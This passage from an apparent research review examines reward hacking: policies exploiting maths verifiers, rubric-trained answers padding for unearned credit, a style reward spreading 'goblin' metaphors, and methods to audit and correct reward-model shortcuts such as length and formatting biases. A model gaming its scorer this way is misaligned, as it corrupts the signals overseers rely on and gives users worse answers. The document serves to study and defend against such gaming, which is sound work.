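They also repeated the comparison with their seeded policies. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9 against 93.3 percent, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. In both studies, however, the fine-tuned verifier's prompt also included the maths question, while the original's contained only the two answers to compare, so the prompt may explain some of the difference.

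The damage also came late in training. At its best point, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 58.1 percent on six maths benchmarks, about the same as with the original verifier (58.3) and better than with the simple program alone (55.1). Stopping at that point would have avoided the damage, but the training reward did not reveal the problem, so developers need an independent check to know when to stop.

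A verifier can be both accurate and hard to exploit. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier in both studies. It accepted almost none of the non-answers, and none of Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited it. Among the newer general models they audited, Qwen3.8 27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5 percent of problems. Qwen3.6 35B also rejected nearly every pattern, but it accepted a stray symbol on 85 percent of problems, a flaw that would barely show in an average over all patterns.

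Low accuracy is still a bad sign. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81 percent accuracy made a policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92 percent improved it.

### Longer answers under rubrics

For the many questions with no single correct answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names at least three symptoms" or "advises seeing a doctor", and add up the points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared the judge's verdicts with those of three leading models.

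Answers grew much longer in all four runs:

| Judge used in training | Growth in length, medical | Growth in length, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Strong | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

With the weak judge, the policy also learned to get credit it didn't deserve. In the medical run, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

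A better judge therefore reduces false credit, but it doesn't stop answers from getting longer. This is likely because about 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewards the presence of something, and less than 9 percent rewards the absence of errors or unwanted content, so adding a paragraph can win points and rarely loses any. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, longer ones tended to meet more of the criteria about presence (a correlation of 0.53) but no more of those about absence.

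This had drawbacks even with the strong judge. The three leading models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78 percent when they judged without one. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by about 1 point, factual correctness fell by almost 1 and conciseness fell by nearly 3. All these judgements come from models, which may share some errors. The policy also improved on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, although most of those criteria also reward answers for including something.

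Later experiments suggest that length is mostly a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training again made medical answers about four times as long. The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Making the answers 42 percent shorter did not restore the physicians' score, but grouping the same rubric criteria and giving points only when a whole group was met recovered about a third of the loss.

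They also edited the untrained policy's answers to see how each change affected the rubric reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore raise its reward by mentioning more items, even if it leaves out the most important advice. The effect depends on the subject, however. On creative and other writing tasks, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

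Rubric rewards can also stop distinguishing between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that responses gained credit by including claims that they were correct. For 41 percent of prompts, all eight responses from one trained model received full marks. On those prompts, every advantage from the rubric is zero, so any remaining training signal comes from other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty.

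### The goblins in ChatGPT

Rewards for style can have similar effects in a finished product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could choose.

OpenAI compared outputs for the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". This reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. Comparing answers to the same problem measures the kind of difference that training acts on. It doesn't prove that the words alone raised the score, since the outputs containing them may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI doesn't report how large the score differences were.

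The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, partly because its instructions also asked for playful language. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to other settings. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples for later models, which gave the habit a second way to spread.

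OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

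## How can one find out which shortcuts a scorer uses?

The most direct way is to apply the definition of a shortcut by editing one feature of an answer without changing its quality and checking whether the score changes. Correlations between features and scores take less work to measure and help to choose which features to test, but they can have the wrong sign. Other methods hide part of the scorer's input, search for unsuspected cues, or have the scorer choose among so many candidates that its flaws become visible.

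### Correlations between a feature and the score

Take two prompts with three answers each.

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 300 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 400, 500, 600 | 6, 5, 4 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is −1, so best-of-N would return the shortest answer for both prompts. Across all six answers, the correlation is +0.54, which could be mistaken for a preference for long answers.

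The pooled figure mixes two comparisons:

$$\sum_{p,i}(x_{pi}-\bar x)(y_{pi}-\bar y) = \sum_p n_p(\bar x_p-\bar x)(\bar y_p-\bar y) + \sum_{p,i}(x_{pi}-\bar x_p)(y_{pi}-\bar y_p)$$

Here $x_{pi}$ and $y_{pi}$ are the length and score of answer $i$ to prompt $p$, $n_p$ is the number of answers to that prompt, and $\bar x_p$ and $\bar y_p$ are their average length and score. The first term on the right compares prompts with each other, and the second compares answers to the same prompt. With lengths in hundreds of words, the terms are 13.5 and −4, so the total is 9.5. The first term has no effect on selection. To remove it, an auditor subtracts each prompt's average length and score from the length and score of each of its answers before calculating the correlation.

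The sign can differ for real scorers too, as it did for the Ai2 reward model in Fein and colleagues' tests.

Even a within-prompt correlation doesn't identify a cause. For example, long solutions may get low scores because they are wrong more often. Controlling for quality helps only as far as the auditor can measure quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where human preference depends only on the quality of the content, but a hidden factor makes better answers longer. A reward model given the length and a noisy measure of quality still gives length a weight of about 0.53. An auditor who regresses scores on length and a rough quality rating faces the same problem, because the regression attributes to length the effect of quality that the rating misses.

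Correlations are also insensitive to rare cues. If a cue adds five standard deviations to the score of one output in 10,000, its correlation with the score is only 0.05. But among tens of thousands of candidates, the one with the highest score would usually have that cue.

### Rewriting an answer to change one attribute

A program can make some edits exactly, such as removing bold type. Changing tone or sentiment requires rewriting, usually by a language model, and the rewriter tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the scorer penalises typos, the rewritten answer scores higher for a reason unrelated to the attribute being tested.

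A simple way to check whether the rewriter changes anything besides the intended attribute is to have it reverse the attribute and then change it back. If it changed nothing else, the scores should return to their original distribution. In a test of this kind for sentiment, using answers from the hh-rlhf data, the reward model ArmoRM's scores did not return.

Their method, RATE, compares the two rewritten versions with each other and leaves out the original. For an answer $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

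$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten without the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts the attribute back. For an answer that lacks it, the rewriter adds the attribute first and then removes it.

Suppose a cheerful tone is worth 2 points to the scorer and correcting the typos is worth 1.

| Original answer | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
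|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, with typos | 5 | 4 (gloomy, corrected) | 6 (cheerful, corrected) | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Gloomy, with typos | 3 | 6 (cheerful, corrected) | 4 (gloomy, corrected) | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

A single rewrite underestimates the effect for one answer and overestimates it for the other. These errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of answer, but an auditor can't assume it has them. With two rewrites, both versions being compared have corrected typos.

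Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must have the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well, but changing length probably doesn't. A model tends to add content when it lengthens an answer and cut content when it shortens one, so the two versions differ in substance even after repeated rewriting. Padding an answer with material it already contains is a cleaner test of length.

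The effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding it is usually more relevant to optimisation, because a policy optimised against the scorer starts to produce the attribute where it didn't before.

The resulting estimate is in the scorer's own units, so an average gain of 0.5 points could be trivial or decisive. To make it easier to interpret, the auditor can divide it by the typical spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, or count how often the edit lifts a wrong answer above a correct one.

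Language models can make fairly reliable edits on simple tasks. For *UNMASK*, a human reviewer checked 100 edits that an automatic evaluator had accepted. Of these, 98 had removed the intended cue and 94 had left the correct label unchanged. But the edited texts were sentence pairs and online comments, and it is harder to keep quality constant when editing a long answer.

### Hiding part of the input

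A partial-input test removes or replaces the question, or part of the answer, and measures how well the scorer still chooses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four scorers of maths solutions in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A small Llama model wrote the solutions for the two Llama-based scorers, and a stronger Qwen model wrote them for the two Skywork scorers. The table gives each scorer's average accuracy on four sets of problems when it chose among eight solutions.

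| Scorer | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Question from another problem | First half of solution removed | Second half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 64.3% |

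Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that the scorers mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. The third and fourth columns partly support this. The Llama outcome scorer raises accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points without it. Removing the question therefore lowers accuracy only from 35.2 to 32.2 percent, but that is more than a quarter of the scorer's benefit. The differences for the Skywork scorers are a point or two at most, so chance could account for much of them.

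The Llama scorers lose all their benefit when given the wrong question, which shows that they use a question when they have one. Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions, which changed one Skywork scorer's scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K. A good scorer should respond this way, because the solution no longer answers the altered question.

Gui and colleagues saw the same pattern on MATH-500, so a scorer that performs well without the question may still use it when it is present. With truncated solutions, scores changed most when only the final answer remained. Xu and colleagues read this as reliance on learned patterns of reasoning, but a bare answer also gives the scorer much less to check, which could explain the change.

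Removing text can also create an input unlike anything in the scorer's training data, as the answer-only version of Gui and colleagues' experiment probably did. An auditor should therefore keep the normal layout and include a version that pairs the answer with the wrong question.

The test also works for search rerankers. If a passage keeps its high score when an unrelated query replaces the real one, something other than relevance is raising the score. The test shows that the cue is in the passage but doesn't identify it.

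### Searching a dataset for unsuspected cues

Rewriting can only test shortcuts the auditor already suspects, and the auditor may not think of the right ones. *UNMASK* automates the search for candidates. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than 300 words", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A program runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that correlate with a label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part. Another model then edits these patterns out of examples to test whether a given classifier's predictions depend on them.

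The strength of each association is an odds ratio. If 60 of 100 answers with a header are the chosen ones, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 30 of 100 answers without a header are chosen, the odds are 0.43, and the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.43, which is 3.5. These are some of the patterns in RewardBench 2:

| Part of the test | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.4 |
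| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answers | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologies, such as "sorry" | Chosen answers | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen answers | 2.8 |
| Ties (several right answers) | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen answers | 3.6 |

This run had no target model and did not include the editing stage. The odds ratios therefore describe the test set and are not evidence of what any reward model does. They show which crude rules would earn points on the test. For example, a scorer that penalises long answers would do well on the Focus part even if it couldn't tell whether an answer stays on topic.

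Some of these patterns are probably not shortcuts. An apology often comes with a refusal, which may be the right response to a dangerous request. The names of the Harry Potter houses may be the correct answers to a question about them.

The *UNMASK* experiments on text classifiers show that a model may not rely on every pattern in its training data. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns in the dataset passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on only six, although both were trained on the same data.

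The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the editing test on both models, but the test had only 27 usable pairs. Removing the pattern changed the predicted probability by 7.4 percentage points on average, almost as much as removing negation words (7.9 points), which passed with 421 pairs. The pattern therefore seems more likely to have failed for lack of data than because the models ignore it.

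The search also misses any cue that a line of code can't detect, such as flattery. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, which could mean that there are no cues or that the search couldn't express them.

### Explaining a scorer's own choices

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from the scorer instead of the dataset. They train a language model to read two answers that a reward model has scored and propose what raised the higher score. They test each explanation in both directions:

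1. Add the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer. The score should rise.
2. Remove it from the higher-scoring answer. The score should fall.

The explainer then trains on the results, so that it favours explanations that pass both tests.

One prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to a worked solution that ends in 24, and 2.4 to a bare answer of 4. Both answers are wrong, so correctness can't explain the preference. The explainer generated the hypothesis that the model rewards step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6.

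A feature can pass both tests without being a shortcut. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of an answer that suggested cattle have wings. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit had also made the answer clearer and more accurate.

With the reward model FsfairX, 48 percent of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36 percent of GPT-4o's and 21 percent of those from an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small, so about a quarter of proposals would pass both tests if edits moved scores up or down at random. He and colleagues don't report a pass rate for random edits, which leaves it unclear how far above chance these results are. Since more than half of the trained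 explainer's proposals fail, an auditor should treat them as leads to follow up.

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for harmful preferences. They took 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human choice and the explanation passed both tests. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations into six suspected shortcuts for RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, adding applications nobody asked for, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

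Requiring that the scorer disagree with people is a sensible filter because it removes preferences that lead to good choices. But it also leaves few of the 50 examples, and some disagreements will be errors in the human labels. The last item on the list contrasts with the finding by Fein and colleagues that the vague hedge they tested lowered scores. A statement such as "80–90% confidence" may impress a scorer because it sounds precise.

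### Benchmarks that control style

A benchmark can make a shortcut easier to detect by varying style and correctness independently. RM-Bench (2024) does this by rewriting a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles each: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The scorer then compares every correct version with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons.

The average over the nine comparisons can still hide a bias towards elaborate style. A scorer might always prefer the more elaborate style and recognise the correct answer only when the styles match. It would win the three comparisons in which the correct answer is more elaborate and the three with equal styles, but lose the other three, for an average of 67 percent. A scorer that ignores style and is right two thirds of the time gets the same average. Only the separate results distinguish the two, because when the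 wrong answer is more elaborate, the first scorer is right 0 percent of the time and the second 67 percent.

RM-Bench is therefore useful for detecting the style preferences it was built around. It is a weaker guide to what happens under strong selection.

### Putting the scorer under optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured this for 14 reward models. Each model chose among up to 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH-500. The researchers then plotted the proxy score and the true accuracy against optimisation pressure and calculated

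$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve for the true reward, $g$ is the one for the proxy score, $x$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $k$ is the end of the tested range. If the curves coincide, $\gamma$ is zero. A high $\gamma$ doesn't require a downturn, because the proxy score may simply rise faster than accuracy.

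Measuring $\gamma$ took more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it from fewer. They compared 16 test designs that differ in where the correct and wrong answers come from and how many comparisons each problem gets. The last two columns give $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the test results account for, for solutions from each of two policies.

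| Correct answers | Wrong answers | What counts as success | Policy: MetaMath-Mistral 7B | Policy: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 before preference training | Correct beats wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Correct beats wrong | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, three styles | GPT-4o, three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
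| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every correct one beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the maths test in the original RewardBench, and scores on it predict almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while machine-written solutions averaged 407. A reward model can therefore separate the two groups by length or style without checking the maths.

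The third row has the same design as RM-Bench. Three versions of one wrong answer all contain the same mistake, whereas wrong answers from different models contain different mistakes, so at least one is more likely to get a high score. The last row also uses a stricter criterion, under which one high-scoring wrong answer is enough for failure, much as it is in best-of-N.

The design that best predicted $\gamma$ did not best predict everything else. One of the designs with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached only 0.74 for the results of reinforcement learning, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law and warn against building a benchmark only to match $\gamma$. Their correlations also come from only 14 reward models and one subject.

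A smaller test with nine reward models examined whether a policy refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tended to give worse results when choosing among 16 answers. The study's own benchmark design, which used varied answers from several models, ranked the reward models better, although a language model judged the outcomes.

None of these scores identifies which cue a scorer uses. A varied test can predict how much a scorer's performance will drop when it is used to select outputs, and a style-controlled test can help explain why, so an auditor has reason to use both.

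### An order of work for an audit

Suppose an auditor has a scorer, the policy it will work with, and 300 prompts whose answers can be checked. The methods above fit together in this order:

1. Sample 64 answers to each prompt from the policy, which gives 19,200 outputs. Score them all, check which are correct, and set half of the prompts aside.
2. Plot accuracy against the number of candidates and calculate the tail excess. A clear fall reveals a flaw in the top scores, but a steady rise doesn't rule one out.
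3. Read the highest-scoring wrong answers, especially where the policy also produced a correct one. Then compare high-scoring and low-scoring wrong answers to the same prompt. This holds correctness fixed, so any feature that separates them is a suspect.
4. Have a language model propose further patterns from the same pairs. Keep those that also appear in the prompts set aside.
5. Edit the strongest suspects into wrong answers, by program where possible and with two rewrites otherwise. Also have the rewriter rephrase some answers without changing any attribute, to measure what rewriting does by itself. Count how often an edited answer overtakes a correct one. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is up to 8 percentage points either way.
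6. Replace each question with one from another prompt. If the ranking barely changes, the scorer makes little use of the question.
7. Estimate the exposure of each confirmed shortcut, so that the patterns the policy already produces get attention first. A pattern that never appears in 19,200 outputs could still occur about once in 6,400, or more often if it is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt.
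8. Optimise against the scorer on a small scale, for example by drawing 1,000 candidates for each of 30 prompts or by running a short training experiment. Check the winners independently and take any new pattern back to step 5.

The last step is worth repeating whenever the scorer or the policy changes, because no fixed set of test answers can be enough to prove that a correction has worked.

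## Does correcting a scorer remove a shortcut or shift the pressure to another?

Either can happen. Several corrections make a scorer less sensitive to the shortcut they target, and some also lead it to choose better answers. But a policy trained against a corrected scorer may get worse in some other way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report one small training experiment in which a length penalty made answers shorter but more often wrong. They also prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot show whether a shortcut has been removed or replaced by another.

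### Adding comparisons that isolate quality

Ordinary preference data often leave open whether quality or a cue made the winner win. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add comparisons that settle the question. Their method, Crome, doesn't require developers to know which shortcuts the scorer uses:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance.
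2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as it can. The better version becomes the winner of a new pair.
3. The method also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and training uses only those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

Suppose one answer about the capital of Australia has headings and another doesn't. Under a question about boiling eggs, both are useless, so a scorer that gives extra points for headings makes an error on the tie. The training loss is

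$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the score difference between the two answers (winner minus loser for preferences) and $\lambda$, here 1, sets the weight of the ties. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if both answers get the same score and 1.13 if the scores differ by 2 points.

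The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of fixed answer pairs, for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that combines answers with other prompts. Chat-Hard contains the trickier conversations.

| Training data | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| With RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
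| With Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome has the best average, mostly because of its safety score, but it does worse than RRM on Chat-Hard. It did worse on Chat-Hard in three of the six combinations of base model and scorer type that Srivastava and colleagues tried. On another benchmark, which rewords answers or adds irrelevant text, a Gemma-based scorer trained with Crome beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of edit.

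In another test, Crome and an ordinary reward model each chose among answers by Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4 compared their choices. With four candidates, Crome won 28 percent of comparisons and lost 14 percent. With 32 candidates, it won 45 percent and lost 22 percent. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its win rate rose because there were fewer ties, so these figures don't show that its advantage grows under stronger selection.

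The ties cover only off-topic answers, so a flexible network could learn to ignore headings in those and still reward them in relevant answers. The results on reworded answers suggest that much of the correction carries over to relevant answers, but not necessarily all of it.

### Dropping or reweighting comparisons

Developers can also keep the answers they have and change how much each comparison counts. The simplest way is to balance the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2024 on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, apparently because the reward model had learned little except length.

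Patterning, a 2026 method, chooses the weights more precisely. It estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's performance on parts of RM-Bench, the style-controlled benchmark from the previous section, then reweights the pairs and retrains the model. Lamparth and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points on one group of easy safety pairs. Patterning's developers traced this drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight weakened the preference for length but also removed evidence that refusing a harmless request is wrong.

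One shortcut may have replaced another, so that the reward model now favours short refusals, or the model may simply have lost useful information. The benchmark results fit both explanations, and nobody trained a policy against this reward model to find out more.

### Averaging several scorers

Ensembles are an older remedy. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that combining several reward models helps against over-optimisation. If scorer $i$ gives an answer its true reward $r^*$ plus an error $b$ that all $k$ scorers share and an error $\varepsilon_i$ of its own, the average score is

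$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i = r^* + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i$$

Averaging reward models shrinks the last term if their individual errors are independent, but it leaves $b$ unchanged. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same shortcuts, so they share much of their error.

Lamparth and colleagues summarise 2024 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which a language-model judge preferred best-of-N answers chosen by an ensemble of reward models to those chosen by a single reward model. However, habits that every model in the ensemble rewarded, such as writing longer summaries, persisted. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable defence against errors specific to one training run, but a poor one against a cue that is common in the data.

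### Editing the scorer's activations

Other corrections change the scorer's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to a score. They need no retraining, which makes them cheap to try on an existing scorer. Fein and colleagues, whose bias measurements appeared earlier, remove a single direction from these numbers. For length, the method has three steps:

1. Give the scorer a long and a short correct solution to each of many problems, and record the final activation $h$ for each solution.
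2. Subtract the average activation of the short solutions from that of the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $p$.
3. For every new answer, subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ before computing the score.

In symbols, for one or more directions $p_k$ at right angles to each other,

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \sum_k \alpha\,(p_k^{\top} h)\,p_k$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Take an activation with only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and the direction $p = (1, 0)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction leaves $(0, 4)$. If each unit of the first number is worth half a point and each unit of the second is worth one, the score falls from 5.5 to 4. The scorer loses everything it encodes in the first number, whether that is length or something useful.

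In the earlier test with confidence labels, the method helped one model and hurt another. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the highest-scoring label and a correct ranking from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based model. Removing them at half strength left the Llama-based model at 0.35. Its preference for confident answers evidently contained real information, which full removal destroyed. For agreement with the user, no setting tested reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without some other drawback, such as less agreement with correct ones.

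The length correction hardly changed general accuracy, which fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five reward models. Fein and colleagues count any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which is generous, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the public leaderboard.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edit the reward model's activations more selectively, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. To find the formatting features, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with formatting marks and a plain copy of each, then looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Their method sets the ten strongest of these to zero, turns the result back into an ordinary activation and runs the rest of the reward model on it.

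This correction raised the accuracy of six Llama-based reward models by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. Most of the candidate features were in the network's second to fourth layers, as might be expected for a superficial cue like bold type.

Even with every feature left on, the conversion changed the reward by about 0.65 to 1.14 points in the ten earliest layers, depending on the layer. It became unreliable in later layers, so Sun and colleagues edited only the early ones. A preference for agreeing with the user depends on the meaning of the whole exchange, so it is probably harder to correct by editing early layers.

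### Two length corrections under selection

The tests above mostly use fixed pairs. Lamparth and colleagues tested two length corrections by using the corrected scorers to choose among 64 answers from a small Llama model. One was the activation method, and the other was a calibration that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The calibration fits a smooth curve of score against length over all answers and subtracts it from each score.

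The calibration succeeded on the measure it targets, the pooled correlation between length and score. Across five reward models, the average size of this correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N depends on the correlation within each prompt. The win rates in the table compare the corrected scorer's choices with the original scorer's, adjusted for length, so 50 percent means no change.

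| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, no correction | With calibration | With activation method | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, activation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
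| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

For three of the four newer models, calibration left a larger within-prompt correlation than before, now in favour of short answers. The previous section's two-prompt example shows how this can happen. Within each prompt, 100 extra words lowered an answer's score by 1 point, but the pooled trend was a gain of 0.54 points. Subtracting the pooled trend increases the within-prompt reduction to 1.54 points. Selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled trend never affected it, but removing that trend strengthens the within-prompt preference that does.

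The activation method reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models and improved the choices of four. For the Ai2 model, it almost eliminated the correlation but made the choices worse, so reducing a length preference doesn't guarantee better answers. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The gain came entirely from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. With the calibration, the Ai2 model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

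Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on both the activation method and the critique of other corrections, so their comparison may favour their own method. They ran the calibration at one standard setting for every reward model. They built the activation direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, and selection also compares answers to the same prompt. The calibration's developers had found that policies trained on calibrated scores had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than policies trained on uncalibrated ones. A calibration fitted within prompts might also avoid the problem in the table.

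### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

So far, the failures concern the shortcut that the correction targets. To see whether a correction can also affect other behaviour, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 steps against Skywork's Llama-based reward model, with a penalty on length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 8$, the penalty is 8 points per 100 tokens. The reported results are averages over four training runs at each of three penalties.

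| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
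| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without the penalty did not change trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked and did no harm.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift from one shortcut to another. Expressions of doubt make an answer longer, so a length penalty discourages them. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model also penalises such expressions, so a short, confident answer scores higher for both reasons.

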